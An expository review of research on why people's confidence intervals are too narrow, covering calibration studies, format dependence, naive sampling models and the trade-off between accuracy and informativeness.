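# Why people's confidence intervals are too narrow: sampling, informativeness and the dispute over rationality

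## What overprecision is and what an explanation must account for

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's judgment is accurate. Psychologists usually measure it with questions that have numerical answers. In a typical one, they ask for a 90% interval for the length of the Nile, meaning a lower and an upper bound that the person is 90% sure enclose the true length. An answer of 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres would miss, because the usual figure is about 6,650.

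A single miss doesn't show that a person's intervals are too narrow, since someone who gives sound 90% intervals should still miss one time in ten. Researchers therefore ask many questions and calculate the hit rate, which is the share of a person's intervals that contain the true value. Calibration is the agreement between that rate and the stated confidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines it over the long run, so that 80% of the statements to which a person gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out true. A person is overprecise when the hit rate falls below the stated confidence. Good calibration does not require much knowledge, since someone who answers "between zero and a billion" nine times and gives an obviously wrong interval the tenth time will have a hit rate of 90%.

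In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated overprecision from two other errors that researchers had also called overconfidence, namely overestimating one's own performance and ranking oneself too high against other people. The distinction matters because those two errors reverse with task difficulty, while overprecision seldom does. On easy tests people tend to underestimate their scores, and on hard ones they tend to think that others did better.

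### Reading an interval off a belief

A curve over all the possible lengths of the Nile can represent a person's belief about its length. The curve is higher where the person finds a length more plausible, and the total area under it is 1. A fractile is the point with a given share of this area to its left. For example, the person thinks there is only a 5% chance that the river is shorter than the 0.05 fractile. If F(x) is the probability the person gives to the river being no longer than x, then the 0.05 fractile is the x at which F(x) = 0.05. A 90% interval ordinarily runs from the 0.05 fractile to the 0.95 fractile, leaving 5% in each tail.

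Researchers can measure this curve with two tasks. In interval production, they set the probability and the person gives the bounds, while in interval assessment they set the bounds and the person gives the probability. Suppose someone's 0.05 and 0.95 fractiles are 4,000 and 8,000 kilometres. Asked for a 90% interval, this person should give those two numbers. Asked how likely the truth is to lie between them, the person should answer F(8,000) − F(4,000) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 90%. The two answers should agree even if the person's curve is far too narrow, in which case both tasks will show the same overconfidence. If the tasks give different results, either people are not basing both answers on one distribution or something intervenes between the belief and the reply.

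### How far hit rates fall short

*A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which Alpert and Raiffa drafted in 1969 but published only years later, set the pattern for this research. They asked students on Harvard courses, most of them at the business school, for five fractiles of each of a series of unknown quantities. Half of the true values should fall between a person's 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles, but in two groups that gave 1,670 distributions in total, only 33% did.

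The outer bounds were worse. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues' table, 46% of the true values in one group fell outside the range from the 0.01 to the 0.99 fractile, where 2% should have. Other students gave 0.001 and 0.999 fractiles, and 40% of the true values fell outside that range, where 0.2% should have. Alpert and Raiffa then showed some groups their results and urged them to spread their extreme fractiles. On ten new quantities, the misses at the 0.01 and 0.99 bounds fell from 39% to 23% in the two groups with 1,670 distributions. This was a real improvement, but the rate was still more than ten times what it should have been.

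Recent measurements look no better. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, analysed 285 online participants' estimates of the brain weight, lifespan, gestation period and sleep time of ten mammals. After each estimate, participants set lower and upper limits that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Average hit rates in the six experimental groups ranged from 29.6% to 33.5%. Everyone then answered the questions again. Some were told to assume that their first estimate was wrong and think of reasons why, and others to work from two similar animals they knew well. Hit rates in the second round ranged from 30.5% to 34.8%, and every group's average changed by less than two percentage points.

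A hit rate near 30% is low even for this literature; Moore and Healy put the usual result for 90% intervals at under 50%. The questions may be part of the reason. A hit rate drops when intervals are too narrow for the errors people make, and it drops further when many people err in the same direction on the same items. In the animal study, most misses occurred because people's estimates and limits were too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned that a short list of questions may include deceptive ones, on which good calibration is impossible. The exact size of the shortfall therefore depends on the items, though someone who didn't know how much a zebra's brain weighs could still have given a wider range.

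Intervals also contain the true value too rarely when people estimate their own work. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken compared the minimum and maximum hours that developers had planned for each activity in three industrial software projects with the hours they actually spent. The developers had meant it to be very unlikely that the actual hours would fall outside these limits, but the limits contained them for only 33%, 44% and 21% of activities in the three projects. In 13 student projects with explicit 90% intervals, an average of 62% of the intervals contained the actual figure.

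Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked a handful of them for intervals for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. In two experiments, the intervals missed 27% and 21% of the time. Forecasters make such judgments daily and learn the answer within a day. This may help explain their results, but it is not a complete explanation, because in another weather study, by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, 28 participants did about as badly as Alpert and Raiffa's students.

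### What any theory has to explain

Several findings fit poorly with the simple explanation that people's intervals are too narrow because they overestimate how much they know.

The most important finding to explain is format dependence, which means that measured overconfidence changes with how researchers ask for the same belief. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards demonstrated this in an early study from 1975, reported by Lichtenstein and colleagues. One group gave fractiles for 20 quantities. Another group saw specific values and stated probabilities, such as the probability that the population of Canada in 1973 exceeded 25 million. The outermost 2% of people's distributions contained 34% of the true values when people gave fractiles, but only 5% when they stated probabilities. The groups had only seven to nine members each, and the figure was still 20% in a variant where people marked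 odds on a logarithmic scale. Gordon Pitz found a difference in the same direction among 44 students who used both methods. However, the nine forecasters studied by Murphy and Winkler did slightly better when they supplied the bounds themselves.

Later experiments have established that question format has a large effect on overprecision. Soll and Klayman obtained higher hit rates just by asking for the lower and upper bounds in separate questions. Moore and Healy, who cite several such studies, add that changing the format changes the degree of overprecision but does not turn it into underprecision.

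The width of people's intervals also barely changes with the confidence level that researchers request. Anyone who reads bounds off a distribution must give a wider interval for 90% than for 50%. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found across five experiments that widths stayed much the same over a broad range of numerical and verbal instructions. As a result, overconfidence was severe for 90% intervals and milder for 50% intervals. Widths also barely changed in an experiment from software research, in which Jørgensen and colleagues gave 105 programming students the same task description and asked each of four groups for an interval at a different confidence level. They measured width relative to each student's best estimate of the hours required. The last column below gives the widths that a normal distribution would require if the 50% group's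 width were correct.

| Confidence requested | Students | Median relative width | Width required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 26 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 24 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 27 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The students never carried out the task, so the experiment cannot show which group was closest to the truth. Each student saw only one confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues expected that a person asked for both a 50% and a 99% interval would make the 99% interval wider, and they did not conclude that the students failed to grasp the difference. But the medians show that people who see a single percentage do not use it to decide how wide to make their interval.

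People also doubt their own intervals. Teigen and Jørgensen found that confidence in 90% intervals could be 50% or less, with hit rates lower still. In the later animal study, Gomilsek and colleagues asked participants at the end how many of the true values lay inside their 90% intervals. The average answer was 61.7%, while the actual rate was roughly one in three. The requested confidence was therefore about 28 points higher than what people believed about their intervals, and that belief was nearly 30 points higher than the actual rate. A theory of why people know less than they think explains only the second gap, and a theory that people merely misunderstand or disregard the "90%" explains only the first.

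Two economic studies are relevant to this split. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, found that changing the requested confidence level had no effect on how confident people felt in their intervals, although people differed a good deal from one another. Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003), in *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, found that combining frequency judgments with monetary incentives reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. Replacing the nominal 90% with people's own estimates reduces it by less in the animal data, by about half, but substantial overconfidence remains in both cases.

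In the 1970s, Hession and McCarthy urged graduate students to make sure that the range between their 0.25 and 0.75 fractiles captured half of the probability. Most of those who adjusted the range made it narrower, although it was already too narrow. In the same decade, Pitz let six people bet on the regions that their own fractiles marked out, and they strongly preferred the middle region, as if it held more than the one-third chance they had assigned to it. So people seem to have more confidence in their 33% and 50% ranges than the labels state, even though they seem to have less than 90% confidence in their 90% ranges. Both patterns would follow if people had one customary range in mind, held with perhaps 50 or 60% confidence, and gave something close to it whatever percentage the researcher named. This is an inference across small studies with different methods, none of which set out to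 test it.

Lack of information does not fully explain the errors either. In an experiment by Thomas Brown, 31 people forecast quantities such as the consumer price index with years of past figures in front of them. For 11 of the 14 questions, the range between the lowest and highest past values would have contained the true value. Yet true values fell outside people's outer bounds 42% of the time, when they should have done so 2% of the time. Knowledge makes some difference. Pitz found that 23% of true values fell in the middle third of people's distributions for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, and 47% for the ages of famous people, the subject he presumed they knew most about. In several of the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people also gave wider distributions when their best guesses were further off, so they had some sense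 of which questions were hard for them. The software projects showed no reliable relation between width and error.

Theorists have proposed several mechanisms to explain these results. Tversky and Kahneman proposed the anchoring account in the 1970s, in which people start from a best guess and move too little away from it in each direction. In the naive sampling model of Juslin, Winman and Hansson, people recall a few similar cases and treat the spread of that small sample as the spread of the whole population. Yaniv and Foster proposed that people trade accuracy for informativeness, accepting a greater risk of being wrong to give an answer that narrows down the possibilities. In motivational accounts, narrow intervals come from the wish to look competent or to feel sure. In accounts based on noise, random error in forming and reporting the bounds lowers hit rates even when the underlying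 belief is unbiased. Other theorists propose that people follow one line of reasoning to an answer and neglect other ways it could be wrong.

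## How small samples from memory produce narrow intervals

The naive sampling model can produce narrow intervals without any motive or faulty reasoning. It treats people as naive intuitive statisticians, an idea Juslin explains in *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician*. On this view, people can describe their own experience correctly but know little about how a sample may differ from its population. A trained statistician with figures for four countries knows that their spread tends to understate the spread of all countries and corrects for it, while a naive one uses the spread of the four uncorrected.

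Juslin, Winman and Hansson set out the full theory in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). Their earlier paper, *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003), describes the procedure step by step, using the population of Burma as an example.

### From a cue to an interval

A person asked about Burma's population reports it if they know it. Otherwise, they recall a fact about Burma, such as that it lies in Asia. This fact, the cue, defines the reference class, here the Asian countries other than Burma. The person then recalls a small number n of countries from this class whose populations they know. In interval assessment, they report the share of these populations that falls between the given bounds as the probability that Burma's does. In interval production, they use fractiles of the recalled populations as their bounds.

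Suppose the four countries a person recalls have 10, 30, 50 and 90 million inhabitants. A 50% interval runs from the 0.25 fractile to the 0.75 fractile, both of which fall between recalled values. The interpolation rule that Hansson and colleagues use puts the lower bound three quarters of the way from the first value to the second, at 25 million, and the upper bound a quarter of the way from the third to the fourth, at 60 million. The same rule gives 13 to 84 million for a 90% interval and 10 to 90 million for a 100% interval, so even a 100% interval doesn't extend beyond the smallest and largest recalled values.

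A second person, asked how likely it is that Burma's population is between 25 and 60 million, may recall four other Asian countries. If only one of them has a population in that range, the person will answer 25%.

### Why the produced interval misses too often

Take the widest interval the procedure allows, from the smallest to the largest of the n recalled cases, and treat Burma's population as one more independent draw from the same distribution. That makes n + 1 values, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. Burma is therefore the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1), and the largest with the same probability. Otherwise it lies inside the range, which happens with probability

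1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The range of three cases contains the truth 50% of the time, and the range of four contains it 60% of the time. Reaching 90% would take 19 cases. These percentages hold for any continuous distribution, including very skewed ones such as the populations of countries. Someone who recalls three or four cases and takes a 90% interval from them will therefore be right 50 or 60% of the time at best. That is not far above the usual result of under 50% that Moore and Healy reported.

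Two errors combine to produce this shortfall. First, a sample understates variance because its members lie closer to their own mean than to the population's. On average, the variance of n cases around their own mean is only (n − 1)/n of the population variance. Second, the sample's mean differs from the population's, and the variance of this difference is 1/n of the population variance. The two fractions add up to one. With four cases, the spread within the sample accounts for three quarters of the population variance on average, and the naive statistician misses the remaining quarter, which comes from the error in the sample's mean.

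Hansson and colleagues estimated how a displaced centre and understated spread affect a 50% interval based on four cases, assuming a normal distribution. They calculated that with understated spread alone, the interval contains 39% of the values in the population. In their simulations, where the centre could also move, it contained 34%. The 39% is too low because they multiplied the interval's width by (n − 1)/n, or 0.75, which is the factor for variance. Width is proportional to the standard deviation, so the correct factor is the square root of 0.75, about 0.87, which gives roughly 44%. The 34% is unaffected because it came from simulation. With the corrected figure, displacement accounts for about ten of the 16 percentage points lost and understated spread for about six, whereas the original figures imply five for displacement and eleven for spread.

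A sample proportion has no such bias. If a share p of the reference class lies between two given bounds, each recalled case has probability p of lying between them, so the expected share of the sample is also p, whatever the sample size. Single answers can still be badly wrong, since a person who recalls four cases can only answer 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. But the errors cancel out on average, so average confidence will match the hit rate.

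This holds only if the cases used to judge the interval are independent of the cases that set its bounds. If the person who produced the interval of 25 to 60 million from populations of 10, 30, 50 and 90 million checked it against the same four countries, they would find two of them inside it and confirm the 50%.

### Simulation and experiment

Hansson and colleagues first ran the procedure on a United Nations list of 188 countries. In each round, the computer picked a target country at random, used its continent as the cue, and drew between three and seven other countries from that continent. It produced 50%, 75% and 100% intervals from the sample and checked whether they contained the target's population. It then drew a new sample to assess the probability that each interval was correct. Over two million rounds, the 100% intervals based on three countries contained the target's population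 only half the time, in line with the formula above. The assessed probabilities were close to the actual hit rates, except that they were moderately too high for the 100% intervals. Hansson and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the sample can never include the target country.

They then gave the task to 40 undergraduates. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals, 40 at each of the three confidence levels. The other twenty were each given one partner's 120 intervals and rated the probability that each interval contained the true population. Both groups therefore worked with the same intervals, whereas earlier studies of format dependence had mostly compared two-sided intervals with one-sided questions, such as whether a population exceeds some figure. After the ratings, the second group produced their own intervals for the same countries.

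Producers were more overconfident than assessors (p = 0.004). When the assessors switched to producing intervals, their overconfidence rose (p = 0.002) to about the producers' level. They had just judged 120 intervals, but still made their own too narrow. Intervals widened as the requested confidence rose, as the fractile rule implies, but the rule does not explain why widths stay flat across confidence levels when each person sees only one level.

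The simulation predicted average overconfidence close to zero in assessment, but the students showed about 0.1, so their average probability was some ten percentage points above the hit rate. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups' samples overlapped. Students asked about Burma may well think of the same few large Asian countries, and an assessor who recalls the countries that set the bounds will find too many of them inside the interval. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and their simulation covered only independent samples. The same gap would appear if the students simply overestimated how much they knew.

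### Interval evaluation as a remedy

If producing intervals causes the overconfidence, asking people to evaluate intervals instead should reduce it. Winman, Hansson and Juslin tested this in two experiments, reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004). The overconfidence almost vanished when participants judged the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity. Hansson's 2005 thesis, *Overconfidence and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Intervals*, extends the result from general knowledge to quantities that participants learned in the laboratory.

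The thesis also confirms the prediction that an interval's placement error should be a constant fraction of its width. The distance between the sample's centre and the population's grows in proportion to the population's standard deviation, as does the interval's width, so their ratio depends only on sample size. This would explain the link between width and error in several early studies, but not its absence among the software developers.

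Hansson and colleagues advise a client who wants to know about next year's interest rate to name a range and ask the banker how likely the rate is to fall within it. This works if the client fixes the range beforehand, but it is less useful if the client wants a 90% interval and keeps adjusting the range until the banker says "90%". If the banker consults the same few remembered cases each time, the final bounds will be near the edges of those cases, where the banker would have put them anyway.

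### What limits the sample

According to the model, people who know dozens of relevant cases use only about four. Its proponents attribute this to short-term memory, which holds roughly two to six items at once. *Are All Data Created Equal?* compares the process to "lazy" algorithms, which store individual observations and compute nothing until a question arrives. This suits someone who cannot foresee the question, but it limits each answer to the observations that fit in short-term memory.

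Experience should therefore do little to improve the intervals people produce, because having more examples in memory does not enlarge the sample they draw from it. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004), in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, tested this with the incomes of 136 fictitious companies in five regions. Thirteen participants went through the whole set twice with feedback, and another thirteen went through it four times. Those with more training later gave more correct point estimates (p = 0.03), but their intervals at 50, 80 and 100% confidence were no better calibrated. A sample size of five best fitted the data from both groups.

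With 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The model predicted that the two groups' intervals would be similar in width, because both groups draw five cases from the same companies. The widths differed, so the extra training evidently had some effect on the intervals.

Later work tested the memory limit more directly. Juslin, Hansson and Winman reported in 2008 that overconfidence is related to working memory capacity, a result Juslin counts among the model's successful new predictions. In the 2007 thesis *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, Hansson concludes that experience alone does not remove overconfidence.

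Experts are often better calibrated, presumably because they have larger samples, and in 2003 Hansson and colleagues counted this as support for the sampling model. But if short-term memory sets the sample size, experts should have no such advantage in producing intervals. The weather forecasters' good results would then need another explanation, perhaps a learned correction.

If older people can hold fewer cases in mind, the sampling account predicts that the intervals they produce should be more overconfident than younger people's, while their probability judgments should be much the same. Hansson's 2007 thesis reports this pattern. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, found nearly the opposite across five studies. In the first, 183 people guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, then gave a probability for each score that another participant might have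 achieved. Older participants gave more concentrated probabilities, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.16). Across all five studies, certainty rose with age when people stated probabilities but not when they gave fractiles or confidence intervals. Many of these judgments concerned other people's scores rather than facts recalled from memory, so the studies don't refute the sampling account, but they leave the evidence on ageing too mixed to give it much support.

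The best evidence that people work from small samples comes from a task that doesn't involve intervals. *Naïve Point Estimation* (Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, 2013) examined how people guess the value of a new case, such as the revenue of an unfamiliar company. If people keep a running summary of everything they have seen, their estimate of the mean should become more accurate with experience, with a standard error of σ/√N after N observations, where σ is the population's standard deviation. They might instead recall n cases when asked, and the standard error would then stay at σ/√n however much they had seen.

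Distributions with two peaks separate these possibilities well. Suppose most companies have either very low or very high revenues. Someone who knows the whole distribution should guess an extreme value to have the best chance of being right. But four cases from such a distribution rarely reveal its shape. A large sample scored −0.18 on an index that is negative for two-peaked distributions and positive for single-peaked ones, while samples of four scored 0.03. A person who relies on four cases will therefore tend to guess near the average of those cases, where few companies lie.

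In four experiments, participants did sometimes guess values that they knew, when asked directly, to be the least likely. Such guesses are hard to explain by ignorance alone, since the same people could report the relevant frequencies. The difference between guessing a value and reporting its frequency resembles the difference between producing an interval and assessing one. Computer models based on small samples predicted the data better than models based on stored summaries, once Lindskog and colleagues had allowed for an additional, unexpected strategy based on recognition.

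### Sampling possible answers instead of remembered cases

Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, incorporate the account of intervals into a theory that also covers probability judgments, estimates, choices, confidence in choices and response times. In their theory, people sample possible answers. Someone who has briefly seen a cloud of dots has an implicit probability distribution over how many there were, but can access it only by drawing candidates, such as 23 dots, then 26. Because the theory does not need a reference class of remembered cases, it applies equally to what people have just seen and to one-off matters such as how long they will live.

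Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw a fixed number of samples, produce an interval from their fractiles, and assess an interval by the share of samples inside it. In one of their examples, a person puts five samples in order and uses the second and fourth as the bounds of a 60% interval, since three of the five samples, counting the bounds, lie within it. But five values divide the number line into six regions, and a new independent draw is equally likely to land in any of them. Only two of the six regions lie between the second and fourth values, so the "60%" interval would contain the new draw one time in three.

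The new assumption is that the samples depend on each other. Drawing independent samples from a distribution requires knowing the probability of every possible answer, which is usually too much to compute. Zhu and colleagues therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms from statistics that move from one candidate answer to another nearby and compare only their relative probabilities. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) note in *The samplr package*, which presents software for such models, that dependent samples carry less information than the same number of independent ones and continue to depend on the starting point.

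Dependence between samples makes the interval narrower and moves its centre further from the distribution's mean. Five independent samples have, on average, 80% of the distribution's variance around their own mean. The other 20% is the average squared distance between that mean and the distribution's mean. If each sample instead has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with every further step, these shares become about 56% and 44%. Sampling in small steps from a starting value also makes the theory similar to Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring account, and Castillo and colleagues use the same software to reproduce anchoring in point estimates. Their simulated intervals are too narrow at every confidence level, which shows how the mechanism behaves but adds no new evidence about people. Dependence is not necessary for overprecision, since independent samples already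 give intervals that are too narrow.

Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why people would leave this error uncorrected. In their theory, people do correct probability judgments by adjusting the raw proportion from a small sample, which is often extreme, toward a prior expectation. Under a uniform prior, for example, a person whose four samples all fall inside an interval would answer (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, instead of 100%. Zhu and colleagues argue that no equally general formula exists for the bounds of an interval, because the right amount of widening depends on the shape of the distribution, which the person does not know.

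This is a good reason for not moving the bounds, but it does not explain why people accept the label. The range of four independent cases contains a new case 60% of the time whatever the distribution's shape, so a person could learn to call it a 60% interval without knowing the shape. When researchers ask, people do lower the label. The 62% average in Gomilsek and colleagues' animal study is close to what four independent cases would justify, but the actual hit rate matches the full range of only two. Since the errors ran mostly in one direction, a more likely explanation than such a small sample is that the animals people had in mind misled many of them in the same way. The naive sampling model does not cover that kind of error because it assumes that people recall an unbiased sample.

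## How the wish to be informative, and other motives, narrow intervals

The sampling models treat an interval as a report of whatever memory supplies, but people may also give narrow intervals because a very wide answer is useless to the person who asked. This could explain why people who expect only about six of their ten 90% intervals to be right don't widen them. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, give the example of a forecast that inflation will be between 1% and 55%, which is very likely to come true but helps no one. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they argue that social norms require speakers to be informative as well as truthful, so an uncertain speaker has to compromise between the two.

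### Scoring error against width

Yaniv and Foster judge an error by the precision that the speaker claimed. If John promises to come at 5:00 and Bill at "fivish", and both arrive at 5:15, John's lateness seems worse. Their formula, which Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, reproduce, gives each interval a penalty:

L = |t − m|/g + α ln g

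Here t is the true value, m the interval's midpoint, g its width, and α the weight on informativeness. The first term is the error measured in interval widths, and the interval contains the true value when this term is at most 0.5. The second term increases by the same amount each time the width doubles.

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested the formula in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference, and the rankings supported it. In one case, participants learned that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and compared two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300". Ninety percent preferred the first, although only the second contains the correct number.

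The formula gives the same result for most values of the weight α. The narrow estimate's midpoint, 145, is off by 14, or 1.4 widths, so its penalty is 1.4 + α ln 10. The wide estimate's midpoint is off by 16, or 0.064 widths, so its penalty is 0.064 + α ln 250. The narrow estimate therefore has the lower penalty whenever α is above about 0.42. According to Isengildina and Mattos, Yaniv and Foster put α at 0.74, which gives penalties of 3.10 for the narrow estimate and 4.15 for the wide one.

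### What a well-calibrated speaker would do

Suppose a speaker knows exactly how uncertain they are and wants the lowest expected penalty. If E is the expected distance between the truth and the midpoint, the expected penalty is E/g + α ln g. Its derivative with respect to g is −E/g² + α/g, which is zero when g = E/α. The best width is therefore the expected error divided by the weight. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, E is about 0.80σ, which gives these hit rates:

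| Weight α | Best width | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 3.3σ | 90% |
| 0.6 | 1.3σ | 49% |
| 0.74 | 1.1σ | 41% |
| 1 | 0.8σ | 31% |

A speaker with perfect self-knowledge could thus produce the hit rates that psychologists usually take as a sign of overconfidence. The hit rate also doesn't depend on how much the speaker knows, because an expert's errors and interval widths shrink together. This may be why business managers had hit rates of only 38% to 58%, much like laypeople's, when Russo and Schoemaker asked them for 90% intervals about their own industries.

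These results assume that listeners give an interval no extra credit for containing the true value. Isengildina and Mattos had 39 students value forecasts of a share price and found that they would pay about $4 more for a forecast that contained the final price, beyond any effect of its width and relative error. If errors are normally distributed, the coefficients from that analysis imply that the most valuable interval would contain the truth about 94% of the time. The sample was small, and the 94% figure depends on the logarithmic form for width, but a preference for precision need not lead to narrow intervals if listeners also care whether the answer was right.

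### The intervals people produce

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) studied the intervals people give rather than listeners' preferences. Three groups of 43 or 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing among scales of different coarseness, such as centuries or decades. The second gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a margin of error. Their intervals contained the correct answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. Excluding answers that covered the whole scale lowers the first group's rate to 46%. Asking for 95% intervals did not produce significantly wider intervals than the other two methods.

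People in the first group were right about as often on coarse scales as on fine ones. Their hit rates were 51% on the second-coarsest scale, 56% on the finest, and between 37% and 55% on the scales in between. If they had used the finest scale for every question, their best guesses would have been right only 5% of the time. So they chose wider intervals when they knew less, as the formula implies. The naive sampling model also implies this, so the result favours neither theory.

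With a weight of 0.74, estimated from listeners' preferences, the formula predicts a hit rate of 41%, close to what speakers achieved. But it doesn't account for the size of the larger errors. If errors were normally distributed, a speaker with a 43% hit rate would need intervals about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95%. The median participant in the 95% group would have needed intervals 17 times as wide, and even the best participant would have needed them five times as wide. Some answers were evidently much further off than a speaker who judged their own uncertainty accurately would expect, and a wish to be informative cannot explain that.

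### Answers that people themselves doubt

If people knowingly give up accuracy, they should have low confidence in some of their answers. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) proposed that people give the most precise answer that reaches some minimum level of confidence, such as 80%. In their experiments, people lowered this minimum when precise answers earned a larger reward. But their model implies that someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out should answer "between 1880 and 1970", which few people would say.

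*Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) added a second requirement, that an answer be at least minimally informative. People who know too little to satisfy both requirements have to violate one. What counts as informative depends on the question. Israeli judges accepted a 30-year range for the date of Franklin Roosevelt's first election but not for the date of David Ben-Gurion's arrival in what became Israel, which every Israeli pupil learns.

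In the main experiment, 24 students answered 20 very hard and 20 moderately hard questions as helpfully as they could for a friend. They could give intervals of any width, and they rated their confidence in each answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith inferred each student's minimum confidence from the point where that student's ratings became much more frequent. This minimum averaged 69%. Another 24 students could also answer "don't know".

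| Questions | "Don't know" allowed | Answers below own minimum | Mean confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | No | 45% | 60% | 37% |
| Very hard | Yes | 20% | 69% | 39% |
| Moderately hard | No | 27% | 71% | 63% |
| Moderately hard | Yes | 15% | 79% | 65% |

Students could have reached their minimum confidence by widening their intervals, but they often gave answers they doubted instead. Those who could say "don't know" did so on 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the others, and far fewer of their remaining answers fell below the minimum. In a further experiment, students had seen the answers to half of the questions in passing beforehand. Their confidence fell below the minimum on 25% of those questions and 45% of the rest, which ruled out the possibility that the hard questions were just unusual.

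Nobody asked the students to state a minimum, so it is inferred from their ratings. A second method of estimating it gave higher rates of violation, and violations were again more common on hard questions. The students also weren't asked for 90% intervals, so the experiment shows what people do when they try to be helpful, not when they try to be 90% sure.

The hit rates in the table also show that the trade-off explains little of the overconfidence. On very hard questions, students who had to answer were 60% confident and right 37% of the time. Leaving out the answers they doubted most raised confidence by nine points but the hit rate by only two, so overconfidence grew from 23 to 30 points. The wish to be informative explains why people give intervals they don't fully believe in, but not why their confidence exceeds their hit rate. That gap needs another explanation, such as small or misleading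 samples from memory.

### Intervals as guesses

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern apply a similar trade-off to guesses in general. They call an answer informative to the extent that it rules out alternative answers. In their formula, the value of a guess is the probability that it is true, multiplied by J raised to the power of the share of alternatives it rules out. J measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. When J = 1, only the probability matters.

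In their example, Joe has a 45% chance of becoming mayor, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe" rules out two of the three candidates, so its value is 0.45 × J^(2/3). "Joe or Don" rules out one, so its value is 0.80 × J^(1/3). "Joe" is therefore the better guess when J is above about 5.6. When J is between about 2 and 5.6, "Joe or Don" is best, and when J is below about 2, the speaker should say only that one of the three will win. "Don" is never the best guess, because it is as informative as "Joe" and less likely to be true.

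Dorst and Mandelkern's formula avoids a defect in Yaniv and Foster's. Suppose someone is sure that a number is either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The expected error from a midpoint of 50 is 50, so with a weight of 0.74 the best width under Yaniv and Foster's formula is about 68, and no interval has a lower expected penalty than 16 to 84. That person knows the interval is wrong, because it contains neither 0 nor 100. Under Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, its value would be zero.

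They simulated speakers with perfectly calibrated beliefs and found that the speakers' intervals became overprecise at a J of about 3 or 4. A simple case gives similar figures. If every value in the possible range is equally likely, an interval that covers a share s of the range has a value of s × J^(1 − s), which is highest at s = 1/ln J. The hit rate is then 91% for J = 3, 56% for J = 6 and 43% for J = 10. The hit rate rises with knowledge. With J still at 6, it would be about 84% for a speaker whose beliefs follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the range. This fits Ackerman and Goldsmith's finding that confidence was lower on harder questions, whereas Yaniv and Foster's formula implies the same confidence on all questions.

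### Why the question's form matters

Dorst and Mandelkern's main contribution to the debate is to explain format dependence. Suppose someone asks for an interval that contains the population of the United Kingdom, and the possibilities are ten bands of 10 million people each, up to 100 million. The answer "60 to 80 million" gains value from being narrower than "50 to 100 million", because it rules out eight of the ten bands rather than five.

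Now suppose we ask the person for a number that they are 95% sure is below the true population. "60 million" and "50 million" are both complete answers, and each rules out every other number the person could have named. The factor with J is the same for both, so the wish to be informative gives no reason to choose the higher bound. The same applies to the upper bound and to questions that ask for a probability, where "95%" rules out as many alternatives as "50%". This would explain why Soll and Klayman found higher hit rates when they asked for each bound separately, and why people admit doubts about their intervals when asked how many are right.

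People may also move single bounds inward to be informative. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that listeners who hear that temperatures will rise by "at least 1.5 degrees" expect a rise not far above 1.5, since a speaker who expected much more would have named a higher bound. If people do move single bounds inward, the account works only if the pressure to be informative is weaker for single bounds than for intervals, and Dorst and Mandelkern do not measure that pressure for either.

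### The objection that people were asked for 90%

A reader of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay objected that intervals that are right half the time may suit everyday conversation, but the researcher asked for intervals that are right 90% of the time, and people only had to widen their usual answer.

Dorst and Mandelkern reply that most studies give people no good reason to do so. If researchers pay for hits, people should give enormous intervals. If researchers reward a 90% hit rate, people can achieve it by giving nine enormous intervals and one that is sure to miss. Dorst and Mandelkern also reply that people answer from habit. They compare the task to the Stroop test, in which people have to name the colour of the ink but tend to read out the word instead. Reading automatically is a mistake in the test but useful almost everywhere else. They concede that they don't yet have a theory of when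 people should stop answering from habit.

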